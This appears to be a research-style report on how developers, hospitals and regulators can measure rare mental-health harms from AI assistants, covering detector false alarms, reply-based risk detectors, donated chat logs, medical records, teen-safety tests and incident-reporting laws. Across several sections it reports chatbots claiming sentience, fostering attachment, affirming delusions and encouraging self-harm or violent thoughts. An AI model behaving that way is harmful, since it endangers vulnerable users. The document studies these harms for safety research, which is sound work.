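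A second check can greatly reduce the number of false alerts. If another model re-examines the 10,090 alerts, confirms 90% of the true ones and dismisses 99% of the false ones, 81 true alerts and 100 false ones remain, so almost half are correct. But the two models may make the same mistakes. For example, both could flag a novelist's chats about suicide. If the second model dismissed only 90% of the false alerts, 1,000 would remain, and only about 7% of the remaining alerts would be correct.

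A good detector would probably also flag most of the 200 users whose psychosis has other causes, because their chats could look much like those of the 100 harmed users.

Whether 10,000 false alarms a month are acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. If the assistant only becomes more cautious and mentions a helpline, a false alarm does the user little harm. Police visits to 10,000 people would do far more damage than the 90 correct alerts could justify. Human review would filter out many mistakes and, at five minutes per alert, would take about five full-time employees, but they would have to read conversations the system was supposed to keep private.

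### Estimating the true number from faulty alerts

A developer who wants only a total doesn't need to know which alerts are right. If it knows the detector's error rates, it can correct the count with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The top of the fraction subtracts the false alarms that the developer expects. The bottom scales up the remainder to account for the cases that the detector missed. In the example, the detector flags 0.1009% of users:

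true rate = (0.001009 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.000009 / 0.899 ≈ 0.00001

That is 1 in 100,000, or 100 users, which is correct. But the formula had to subtract 10,000 expected false alarms from 10,090 alerts, so a tiny error in the specificity ruins the result. The table shows what happens if the developer believes that the specificity is 99.9% and is slightly wrong:

| True specificity | Alerts in a month | Estimated cases |
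|---|---|---|
| 99.89% | 11,090 | About 1,210 |
| 99.90% | 10,090 | 100 |
| 99.91% | 9,090 | About −1,010 |

The same error would hardly matter for a common problem. If 1 million of the 10 million users were affected, a specificity of 99.89% instead of 99.9% would change the estimate by about 1,000, or 0.1%.

The developer could measure the specificity by running the detector on people it knows to be unharmed. With 100,000 of them, it would expect about 100 false alarms, give or take 10. When the developer applies the rate to all its users, that uncertainty of 10 becomes about 1,100 cases. Reducing it to 50 cases would require about 49 million unharmed people, five times the number who use the assistant. Somebody would also have to confirm that they were unharmed, which is hardly possible if nobody may read their conversations.

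Even if the developer knew the specificity exactly, the number of false alarms would vary by about 100 from month to month by chance. The estimate would be 100 cases with a standard error of about 112. If the harm doubled, the detector would send 90 more alerts, which the developer could easily mistake for ordinary variation. Differential privacy at ε = 1 adds noise with a standard error of only 1.4 to a total, so for rare harms, the detector's mistakes limit what the developer can learn from a private count far more than the privacy protection does.

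### Detectors that read only the assistant's replies

A developer can avoid part of this problem by counting what its assistant does instead of what happens to users. Risk factors are far more common than harm, and the developer can change its model to reduce them. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, tested this approach at Microsoft. Their detectors read the assistant's replies and not the user's messages, and look for eight behaviors:

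- claiming to be conscious
- claiming a human life story
- claiming to have a body
- claiming to have emotions
- encouraging attachment, for example by asking the user to stay because the assistant would miss them
- presenting itself as better than human relationships
- promising to agree with the user whatever happens
- helping the user spy on someone else

Real examples with suitable labels are scarce, so the researchers provoked the behaviors with artificial conversations. They collected 47,062 replies from versions of Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT. Language models judged each reply three times for each of the eight behaviors, and the majority judgment became the label. Of the 373,873 resulting labels, 2.7% were positive. One human annotator checked 2,959 labels and agreed with 92.4% of them.

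The best detector worked in two stages. A simple statistical formula for each behavior picked out suspicious replies from their embeddings, and a large language model then examined only those. On held-out replies labeled by humans, 86% of the detector's flags were correct and it found 76% of the true examples, averaged over the eight behaviors. All the detectors were weakest at recognizing claims of emotion, perhaps because "I'm sorry to hear that" is both an expression of feeling and ordinary politeness.

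The test replies contained far more examples of the behaviors than normal traffic does, so precision would probably be lower in everyday use. Akpinar and colleagues also tried the detector on existing collections of real chats. In a small set of replies from conversations with signs of delusion, 97% of its flags were correct. In chats with the companion app Replika, 76% were correct, with a wide margin of error. Many Replika replies contain stage directions in which the character touches or hugs the user. The language model on its own often classified these as claims to have a body, though they may only be role-play, which the researchers had left out of the training data.

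The flagged replies came in clusters. Across 705 conversations with signs of delusion, an assistant that had just encouraged attachment was 7.3 times as likely as average to do so again in its next reply. The equivalent figure for claims of emotion was 3.6 times. Some clustering would occur even if no conversation got worse over time, because some conversations contain many more of these replies than others. Still, a run of flags in one conversation is a better reason for concern than a single flag.

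To see how the detector might behave in ordinary traffic, the researchers ran it on 10,066 replies from WildChat, the public chat collection. They report that the two-stage detector flagged 1.5% of replies and the language model alone flagged 0.4%. These figures may have been swapped, because the two-stage detector is supposed to flag only replies that the language model also flags. WildChat averages about 2.3 replies per conversation. If the imaginary assistant's 200 million monthly conversations were similar, the detector would flag between 2 and 7 million replies a month, depending on which rate is correct.

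No developer could treat every flagged reply as a possible injury, but it could compare the totals for two model versions. If an update doubled the share of replies that encourage attachment from 0.1% to 0.2%, the monthly number of such replies would rise from about 470,000 to 940,000. The developer would notice the increase within a day, provided the detector made similar mistakes on both versions. Akpinar and colleagues leave the question of which patterns predict harm to future research.

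Detectors that read only the replies also miss some harms. The eight behaviors don't include agreeing with a delusion, which is hard to recognise without the user's message. "Yes, you're right to be suspicious" could be good advice about a phishing email or could confirm a user's belief that the neighbours are poisoning them. These detectors would also miss a confident wrong answer about medicines.

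The privacy benefit is smaller than it sounds, because assistants often repeat what users tell them. A reply that begins "I'm so sorry your husband hit you last night" reveals as much as the message it answers. The detectors should therefore run where the reply already exists in readable form and send out only counts. This would be possible under ZDR or inside protected hardware. The tested version uses an OpenAI embedding model in the cloud, so running it on a phone would require replacing that model.

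### The case against scanning on users' devices

When a conversation never leaves the phone, a monitor has to run there too. A difficult precedent is Apple's plan, announced in August 2021, for iPhones to check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its storage service. The phone would reduce each photo to a short code called a NeuralHash and compare it with codes from child-protection organisations. Resizing or compressing a photo would barely change its code. Cryptography would hide the results from Apple until an account had about 30 matches. Apple staff would then look at the matching images and report confirmed cases.

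Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. The estimate is that low mainly because the system required 30 matches before flagging an account, and unrelated photos are very unlikely to cause 30 accidental matches in one account. A threshold would help much less with conversations, because the same user tends to cause the same mistake repeatedly, as a novelist who writes about suicide every evening would.

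Security researchers and civil liberties groups protested, and Apple postponed the plan after a month. In October 2021, *Bugs in our Pockets*, by fourteen prominent computer scientists including Ross Anderson, Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, argued against such systems. It objected that scanning would search everyone's devices without any suspicion, using each phone on behalf of someone other than its owner, and that only a policy would limit the search to abuse images. It also warned that a government could order the company to add codes for political material, and users would never know because they can't read the codes.

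They also doubted that scanning would work well against criminals. Anyone who owns a phone can take the scanner apart and learn how to evade it, or make harmless pictures that set it off. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced two different images with the same code.

Apple replied that it would refuse government demands to expand the list and would include only codes that at least two child-protection organisations in different jurisdictions had supplied. Apple also said that a second, secret check on its servers would catch manufactured matches. In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials in British intelligence, argued that careful design could answer many of the objections, and found no reason why scanning on devices could not be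 safe in many situations. Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer then designed some of the missing safeguards in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023). Their methods let a company prove that outside groups approved its list and that particular lawful images are not on it, and guarantee that people eventually learn of false matches.

These proofs make it much harder to change the list secretly, but they don't stop a government from openly requiring changes by law. Apple dropped its plan in December 2022. The following year, it said one reason was that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance, which was close to what critics had argued.

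The objection to searching private material applies less strongly to a cloud-based assistant, because its model has to process the user's words to reply, whereas a messaging service can deliver a message without reading it. A safety check run where the model processes the text doesn't give any new computer access to it. But an alert may lead to a suspended account or a call to the police, and people who know this may stop asking about an illness or an abusive partner.

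The danger of expansion is greater for conversations than for photos. Apple's list could be used to find only copies of images already collected. A language model follows written instructions, so a government could find people asking about abortion or a protest by having just one sentence added to those instructions. Public attestation would let experts notice the new program, if the law allowed the company to publish it.

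Evasion matters less when the aim is to protect users. A hacker will study the monitor and rephrase requests, but someone who believes a chatbot is sentient has no reason to hide that belief. Such users could still move to an unmonitored app if they felt watched.

For a model that runs entirely on the user's device, the objections from 2021 apply almost in full, because nobody else would otherwise process the conversation. Someone running an open-weight model could also delete the monitor. The least intrusive design would keep the alert on the device. Apple still offers a feature like this, which blurs nude pictures on children's phones without notifying Apple. A local monitor could suggest a break or a helpline, and ask the user whether to send a report.

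## Evidence from public posts, donated chats, health records and test accounts

Outside researchers can study harm without an AI company's logs or permission. They can read public posts, collect chats from harmed users, search medical records, or test an assistant from their own accounts. Encryption and zero data retention don't block these methods, because the evidence comes from users, hospitals and the researchers themselves.

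### What people post in public

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, looked for AI harms in Reddit posts. Working at Google, they picked the 1,000 Reddit forums with the highest share of posts about AI harm in May and June 2026, then collected 5.7 million posts from those forums, going back to January 2025. One of Google's Gemini models selected 575,000 posts that described a harm or a worry about one, summarized each, and reduced the summaries to short phrases such as "sycophancy and excessive agreement". The model then merged similar phrases and sorted the most common ones into 12 categories of harm with 47 subcategories.

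Forty-five percent of the posts expressed frustration with a product, and 14% (about 80,000) concerned psychological distress. A post could fall into several categories.

The method is good at finding new kinds of harm. One of its subcategories, grief after a company changes or withdraws an AI companion, was missing from all the expert lists of AI harms that Rowe and colleagues reviewed. About 8,500 posts described this grief. They peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. The researchers could see the effect within days. But the method could still miss a harm that only a handful of people describe, because the model built its categories from the 20,000 most common of 43,000 merged phrases.

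To check the selection, two researchers read 50 posts that the model had selected and 50 that it had rejected. The published error rates imply that 35 of the selected posts were about AI harm and that the model had wrongly rejected one of the other 50. At that rate, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts it selected were probably not about AI harm. Rowe and colleagues report that the model found 97% of the relevant posts, but that would hold only if it had selected as many posts as it rejected. It rejected roughly 5 million. If one in 50 of those was relevant, the model missed about 100,000 posts and found closer to 80% of the relevant ones. A single error in a sample of 50 is too little evidence to be sure of either figure.

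Posts can't provide a rate of harm, since one person may post ten times and most users never post. The number of harm posts rose over the 18 months, but part of that rise may be because the team chose the forums with the most complaints at the end of the period, which favors forums where complaints were growing. Posts also can't establish cause, because they contain only the poster's view of what happened.

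Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and Rowe and colleagues expect their data to underrepresent harms to women, older people and people who don't speak English. More than 70% of the posts describe harm to the person posting, so fewer come from relatives. Users who are still deluded are probably underrepresented too, because the model that selects posts might miss a happy post by someone who believes their chatbot has become conscious.

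### Chats that harmed users donate

Users can give researchers their own chat histories, which show how a harm developed. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had suffered psychological harm. One of them had died by suicide. The researchers found some cases through a public call between September 2025 and January 2026 and others through the Human Line Project, a Canadian support group.

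A language model checked every message for 28 features, such as a chatbot claiming to be conscious. Its labels agreed moderately with the researchers' own on 560 messages (kappa of 0.57). For sensitive topics, the researchers read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts.

Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21% of their messages, and told users that the user or the user's ideas had great significance in 37.5%. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, but encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. When a user expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other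 messages. Romance may keep people talking, or the most attached users may both talk longer and express more romance.

These histories can span months, whereas Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations had to treat each conversation separately. But a sample of harmed users gives no rate of harm, and it can't even show which features of a chat are dangerous. In 18 of the 19 histories, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. Suppose that 95 of the imaginary assistant's 100 harmed users had seen such a claim. What this means depends on the other 10 million users:

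| | If 5% of all users saw the claim | If 95% of all users saw the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Users who saw it | 500,000 | 9.5 million |
| Harmed users among them | 95 | 95 |
| Their risk | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Users who did not see it | 9.5 million | 500,000 |
| Harmed users among them | 5 | 5 |
| Their risk | 1 in 1.9 million | 1 in 100,000 |

Users who saw the claim are 361 times as likely to be harmed as other users in the first case, and equally likely in the second. The harmed users' chats would look the same in both cases, so researchers would also need chats from users who weren't harmed to tell the cases apart.

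Moore and colleagues left out chat histories that showed no sign of delusions, so we can't use the fact that all 19 histories in their sample contained delusional thinking to estimate how often harmed users are deluded.

### Surveys and searches of medical notes

A survey of the general population can estimate what share of people report a harm, because it includes people who were not harmed. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of American adults had used a large language model in the week before a national poll in May 2026. Among users, 22% said they had felt manipulated and 39% said they were growing too dependent on it for answers. Some surveys ask about opinions instead of experience. For example, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them* (Yam, 2026) found that more Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for emotional support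 than think they help.

Surveys work for common experiences such as these but fail for rare ones. A survey of 100,000 of the imaginary assistant's users would include, on average, one person harmed in the past month. If one respondent in 200 ticked the wrong box, the survey would also produce 500 false reports.

Psychiatric records are a better place to look for severe harm. A Danish group led by Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found mentions in the records of 126. In 38 cases, chatbot use seemed to have worsened the patient's condition, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients. Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to cope with loneliness or understand their symptoms.

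*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* describes a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among 215,712 people who had received mental health care there, the researchers found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, or 0.013%. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these patients and had set off new symptoms in 3 who had previously been healthy.

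The Danish figure for delusions alone is 0.020%, which is fairly close. Both figures are probably far too low, because neither hospital system routinely asked patients about chatbots. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* surveyed young Americans and found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63.3% of those had told nobody. Even patients who mention a chatbot may not reveal what they told it, according to the literature review *The Parallel Consultation*. Trends over time are also unreliable. Mentions of chatbots in the Danish notes rose, but Østergaard attributes part of the rise to staff becoming more aware of the technology.

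The Vanderbilt paper says that its 0.013% figure converges with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The resemblance is probably a coincidence. The Vanderbilt figure is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's figures are shares of users and messages in a week, and most of the signs OpenAI counted may have nothing to do with harm from ChatGPT.

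### Studying records that stay where they are

A single hospital sees few cases, and pooling several hospitals' records would create a large and sensitive database. The FDA's Sentinel system studies drugs without pooling records. Insurers and healthcare organizations keep their own records but convert them to a common format, so the same program can run on all of them. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating center sends out a program. Each organization runs it on its own computers, checks the output and returns totals, such as how many people took a drug and how many of them had a stroke within 30 days.

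A similar system for AI could ask hospitals to find patients with a first episode of psychosis, match each to a similar person without psychosis, and count how many in each group had used a chatbot intensively in the months before. Three hospitals might return these invented figures:

| | Psychosis, intensive use | Psychosis, no intensive use | No psychosis, intensive use | No psychosis, no intensive use |
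|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 50 | 70 | 14 | 106 |
| Hospital B | 40 | 60 | 9 | 91 |
| Hospital C | 30 | 50 | 7 | 73 |
| Total | 120 | 180 | 30 | 270 |

No patient's record leaves the hospital. Very small counts could still identify someone, but hiding counts below 11, a common minimum in US health statistics, would remove two of the figures above. Secure aggregation would avoid that problem by adding up the hospitals' counts before anyone saw them.

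Medical records don't show when a patient has used a chatbot, as they would for a prescription drug. When a pharmacy dispenses a drug, it records the product, quantity and date, and the insurer usually gets a copy. Even basic estimates of how many patients use chatbots for their mental health are largely absent, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German clinic.

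Doctors could create a record of patients' AI use by asking about it. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* proposes questions about how and why patients use AI, how attached they are to it, whether it affects their sense of reality, and how it affects their daily life. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, suggests also asking which models patients use and how often. Researchers could count the answers with a query only if doctors entered them in standard fields, with dates, rather than as free text.

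Patients may not remember their use of an AI assistant well, especially after a psychotic episode. With their consent, a hospital could instead take the hours of use from the phone's screen-time record, which contains no messages. This record would also cover apps that run a model on the phone, for which no company has a record of use. It would not show the model version or include chats on a laptop.

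### Two designs that test for cause

A case-control study starts with people who have an illness and compares their past with that of similar people who don't. The hospitals' totals are a study of this kind. Of the 300 patients with psychosis, 40% had used a chatbot intensively, compared with 10% of the 300 people without it. The usual measure is an odds ratio, calculated as for spontaneous reports:

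odds ratio = (120 / 180) / (30 / 270) = 6

The figures come from the imaginary assistant and assume that 1 million of its 10 million users use it intensively and that it harms only them. Of the 200 episodes with other causes, 20 would then occur among intensive users. Adding the 100 that the assistant causes gives 120 episodes per million intensive users, compared with 20 per million other users, so intensive users have six times the risk. The study gets the same ratio from 600 people. It can also estimate how many episodes the assistant caused. If intensive use multiplies the risk by six, five of every six episodes among intensive users are additional, or 100 of the 120.

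This reasoning fails if people turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. In the weeks before a first episode of psychosis, many people sleep badly, avoid their friends and become preoccupied with strange ideas, all of which could lead them to use a chatbot late into the night. Suppose the assistant harms nobody, but half of the 200 people who become ill that month begin using it intensively after their first symptoms. The odds ratio would be (100 / 100) / (30 / 270), or 9, so this harmless assistant would look more dangerous than the harmful one.

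In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed 1,004 young American adults. Those with signs of elevated psychosis risk were no more likely than others to have tried generative AI, but their odds of using it intensively were 1.7 to 2.6 times as high, depending on the measure. Because each person answered only once, the results can't show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first.

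Researchers can reduce the problem by counting only chatbot use before the first symptom, which relatives may be able to date. They would have to look back a long way, because the median duration of chatbot use was 12 months among the 64 people in Morrin and colleagues' data whose reports gave one. Researchers could also ask about hours spent on video games or social media. If patients had increased those just as much, the illness would be a more likely explanation for their heavy chatbot use. News coverage could still distort the answers, because patients who have read about "AI psychosis" may try harder to remember their chatbot use than healthy people do.

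The self-controlled case series, which the statistician Paddy Farrington developed in the 1990s for studies of vaccines, compares each person with themselves at other times. It needs only people who had the event. Suppose 200 people with bipolar disorder each went to an emergency department with mania once in a particular year, and each used a chatbot intensively for 8 of that year's 52 weeks. If the two were unrelated, about 31 of the visits should fall in those weeks. If 60 do, the rate was more than twice as high during intensive use:

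rate ratio = (60 / 8) / (140 / 44) ≈ 2.4

Family history, sex and childhood can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both periods. This is a great advantage when heavy chatbot users differ in many ways from other people. But a person's state of mind changes from week to week, so it could still explain the difference. Someone in the first days of mania may chat all night and then go to hospital, regardless of what the chatbot wrote.

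If nearly all the excess visits fall in the first few days of intensive use, the mania probably came first. Excess visits that begin several weeks later are more suggestive of harm from the chatbot, since users who come to harm tend to drift towards delusions or a crisis "over days or weeks", according to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*. But mania can also build up over weeks without a chatbot, so timing alone can't establish the cause. Hospital stays can also interrupt chatbot use, which biases the comparison unless the analysis accounts for it.

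A model update is a cleaner test because the company chooses the date, and users get the new version whether or not they are ill. Suppose an update to the imaginary assistant doubles the harm from 100 to 200 cases a month. First episodes of psychosis among its users would rise from 300 to 400 a month, well beyond the change of about 17 expected from chance alone. Hospitals that recorded which assistant their patients used would notice the increase. Without that record, they could only count all first episodes. A country of 300 million people would have more than 6,000 of these a month, so an increase of 100 would be hard to tell from ordinary variation.

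### Tests with simulated users

Researchers can also pose as users and record how an assistant responds. This works even if the product encrypts every chat, because the researchers are reading their own conversations.

The largest recent test of this kind examined ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17 that OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports on more than 4,000 prompts. The institute is part of the non-profit Common Sense Media and gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates. It had tested ChatGPT's teen accounts in July and early August, and after the launch it repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts.

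Some protections worked. For example, ChatGPT refused to take part in explicit sexual role-play. But after the launch, it failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than a quarter of the conversations where the testers thought it should have. It also continued to talk like a friend to teens who treated it as a person. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged that age.

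Parents can link their ChatGPT account to their child's and receive a notification in some high-risk situations. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that a tester posing as a 13-year-old talked about harming herself for 15 minutes on a new linked account, and the parent received no alert. Conversations of up to an hour on other accounts also produced no alerts. In all, the institute discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts without receiving an alert. By the rule of three, the true alert rate on such accounts could still be as high as about a quarter.

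The testers did receive alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and the institute infers that the system depends on accumulated history. OpenAI may have designed it that way to limit false alarms, but a teenager in crisis may have opened an account that day. Finding this gap required testing both old and new accounts, because results from new accounts alone would have suggested that the alerts never work.

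Because testers choose the conditions, they can change one thing at a time and learn what affects the assistant's behavior. The comparison before and after the launch is an example, although OpenAI may have made other changes to ChatGPT in the same weeks. The results don't show how often users come to harm. If 1,000 of the imaginary assistant's users needed a crisis referral in a month and it missed a quarter of them, 250 people would not get one. The test measures the share missed, but it can't show how many users needed a referral or how many of the 250 would have been safer with a phone number.

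Many tests are also much shorter than the conversations that worry clinicians. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, found that chatbots often fall short of clinical standards when researchers give them invented cases. For example, *Sensing but not alerting* (Nouyed, Kozlowski and colleagues, 2026) found gaps in ChatGPT's referrals when simulated patients described skin complaints that can have a psychiatric cause. Such tests can catch a bad answer to a single question but are less likely to catch an assistant that gives in after three weeks of discussion.

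Donated chats offer a way around this. *DelusionEval* (2026) takes 677 conversation histories from the chats of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and has current models continue them. The researchers check the new replies for 16 behaviors linked to such spirals and compare them with the original chatbot's replies. They find that current models still show these behaviors. The histories are realistic, but they include an earlier model's replies, so a newer model that would have challenged the user's belief on the first day has to continue a conversation in which the chatbot has already agreed for weeks.

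## Reports that the law requires of companies

In the United States, a drug company has 15 calendar days to tell the FDA about a reaction to its medicine that is serious and does not appear on the drug's label, according to *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. A reaction is serious if, for example, the patient died or went to hospital. The company includes other reactions in periodic reports, which are quarterly for the first three years and then yearly. It has to report a reaction even if it doubts that the drug was to blame, and it may deny that the report is an admission of fault.

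The 15 days begin when the company receives the information, so if the rule set only a deadline, companies would benefit from not finding out. The rule therefore also requires them to review what they learn from any source, foreign or domestic, and to have written procedures for surveillance. An FDA inspection guide from 2004 tells inspectors to obtain copies of these procedures and check the staff's qualifications if they find serious problems. A company that doesn't keep the records or file the reports can lose its approval to sell the drug.

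The second duty, to listen for reports of harm, matters even more for AI because an AI company can decide how much it learns. Zero data retention and client-side encryption protect users, but they also leave the company with less to report if its duty covers only the harms it discovers. The company may prefer not to know, since a report could help a family sue. A duty to listen would still work if staff couldn't read any chats, because the company would have to offer a report form, follow the news and court filings, and reply to families who write to it.

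Legislators would have to adapt the drug rule for AI. The imaginary assistant would prompt about 18 reports a month, but an automated monitor could also send about 10,000 alerts, nearly all of them false. If those alerts counted as information "from any source", the reports would be hard to find among them. To prevent this, an AI rule could start the reporting period only when the company has evidence that a particular person was hurt.

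Chatbots also have no label that lists expected reactions. A company might add "may reinforce delusions" to its terms of service and argue that such cases now belong in the slower periodic report.

### Which laws would cover a single suicide

Few AI laws require a company to report an individual suicide or psychotic episode linked to a general-purpose assistant. The EU's rules for the most capable models come closest to requiring this.

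| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 | Would one case count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death | Original start date August 2, 2026, subject to the Digital Omnibus | Yes, but general-purpose assistants are usually not high-risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025 | Probably, if the company learns of it and sees a link |
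| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Once a year | Reports begin July 1, 2027 | Only in a total, if the user was shown a crisis referral |

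Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but not ordinary conversation. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, is meant to postpone the rules for most high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest. The delay makes little difference to general-purpose assistants, most of which would not fall under Article 73 anyway.

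Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the models behind the main assistants. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, quotes the requirement that their developers "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents. The duty to "keep track of" incidents makes this rule closer to the drug rule than any of the American laws are. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and other developers have signed, suggests that companies follow news, social media and incident databases, and tell users how to report. It allows 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to mental or physical health. Like the FDA, the Commission states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

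The Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to a person's health, among other outcomes. It sets no minimum number of victims, so one suicide appears to qualify. But the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has widely criticised the definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined. If an assistant agreed with a deluded user, the company could argue that the assistant was not malfunctioning, since its training had made it agreeable. It could also argue that the user would have fallen ill anyway.

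SB 53 and the RAISE Act address catastrophic risks. Both target developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in revenue, according to FKKS's *Everything You Need to Know About U.S. AI Legislation and Regulation*, though SB 53's reporting duty also covers smaller companies that train such models. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Companies must tell California's Office of Emergency Services if such a risk materialises, or if the theft or loss of control of a model results in injury. They must also report a model that deceives them in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A suicide after months of ordinary chats meets none of these reporting criteria, unless a court read "loss of control" very broadly.

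Illinois had enacted a similar law, SB 315, by August 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026). In its *public policy agenda* (2026), OpenAI supports all three state laws and wants a federal framework to replace state rules on the same frontier risks. A federal framework would also need clear terms. In comments on one proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, a reportable "critical" incident still had no settled definition.

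Companies may also build their internal procedures around catastrophes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company detects and reports critical safety incidents. Its risk tiers cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If a user gradually becomes delusional, the harm doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, although it could meet the EU's definition of a serious incident.

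The laws on companion chatbots are closer to the cases in the news, but they mostly require companies to report totals. California's SB 243 covers any system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", except bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. LAist's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health* reports that the law covers ChatGPT, which seems right given the broad definition. But a legislative analysis of *SB 243* contrasted general-use models such as ChatGPT and Gemini with products marketed as companions, so a company might still dispute that it is covered.

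Washington and Oregon followed with their own laws. According to the law firm Miller Nash, both states require operators to publish their figures online instead of sending them to an agency. Oregon's definition is narrower than the other two states' definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026). The forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

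California then added SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine and applies to children. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that operators must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. In *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the bill as it stood in June, before later amendments. That version gave operators 12 hours to alert a parent whose account was linked to the child's. It also required a public channel where outsiders could report incidents to the operator and see other people's reports. It did not require operators to tell the state when a child died.

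### What a count of crisis referrals reveals

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is a useful test of how much a regulator can learn without personal data. From July 2027, each operator must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times it showed users a crisis referral, such as a suicide hotline number, in the previous calendar year. It must also describe its procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The law forbids operators from reporting anything else, including information that identifies users. The office then publishes the data.

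Companies can keep this count without storing conversations. A program can add 1 to a counter whenever it shows the notice and then discard the chat, even under zero data retention. If the model runs on users' phones, secure aggregation could add up the phones' counters.

But very different services can produce the same total. Suppose two assistants each have 10 million weekly users, and 0.15% of them, or 15,000, show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT in 2025:

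| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Users in crisis each week | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Share the assistant recognises | 90% | 45% |
| Users who see a referral | 13,500 | 6,750 |
| Referrals per user that week | 1 | 2 |
| Referrals reported for the year | 702,000 | 702,000 |

B misses more than half of the users in crisis, yet both operators report 702,000 referrals. Missed referrals lower the count, so a bad detector can make it look as if fewer users were in danger. False alarms raise the count. If an operator's total grew by half the next year, its assistant might have gained users, its detector might have become more sensitive, or more people might have been suicidal.

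The total also would not reveal the harm that the imaginary assistant causes. Even if each of its 100 harmed users a month saw one referral, they would account for only 1,200 of the 702,000 referrals a year. If the harm doubled, the total would rise by less than 0.2%.

The Office of Suicide Prevention could still learn something from these reports. If a service with millions of users reported only a few dozen referrals, its detector would probably be broken. If referrals dropped suddenly after an update, the office would have reason to question the operator. The published procedures might explain some differences between companies' referral counts, for example if one company repeats the hotline number in every reply and another shows it once a day.

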